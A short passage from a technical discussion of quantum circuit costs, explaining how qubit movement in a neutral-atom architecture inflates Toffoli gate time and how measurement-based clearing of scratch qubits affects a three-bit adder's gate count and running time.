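Moving data can take longer than running the gates. In the neutral-atom design, a Toffoli gate takes as long as 19 measurements. It would take only 4 if its qubits were already in the processor, and most of the other 15 are spent moving qubits in and out. A smaller version of the machine, whose processor holds only 10 logical qubits, uses about 2,200 fewer atoms but takes more than three times as long to run the same circuit. Two circuits with equal Toffoli and qubit counts could therefore run at very different speeds if one used the same few qubits repeatedly and the other used qubits spread across the memory.

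Ignoring Clifford gates works well on this machine because it folds them into later measurements, so they take no extra time. Clearing a scratch qubit by measurement does take time, about a quarter as much as a Toffoli gate. In the three-bit adder described earlier, clearing qubits this way cuts the Toffoli count from five to three, or 40%. Excluding the time spent moving qubits, the adder's running time falls from the equivalent of 20 measurements to 14, or only 30%.
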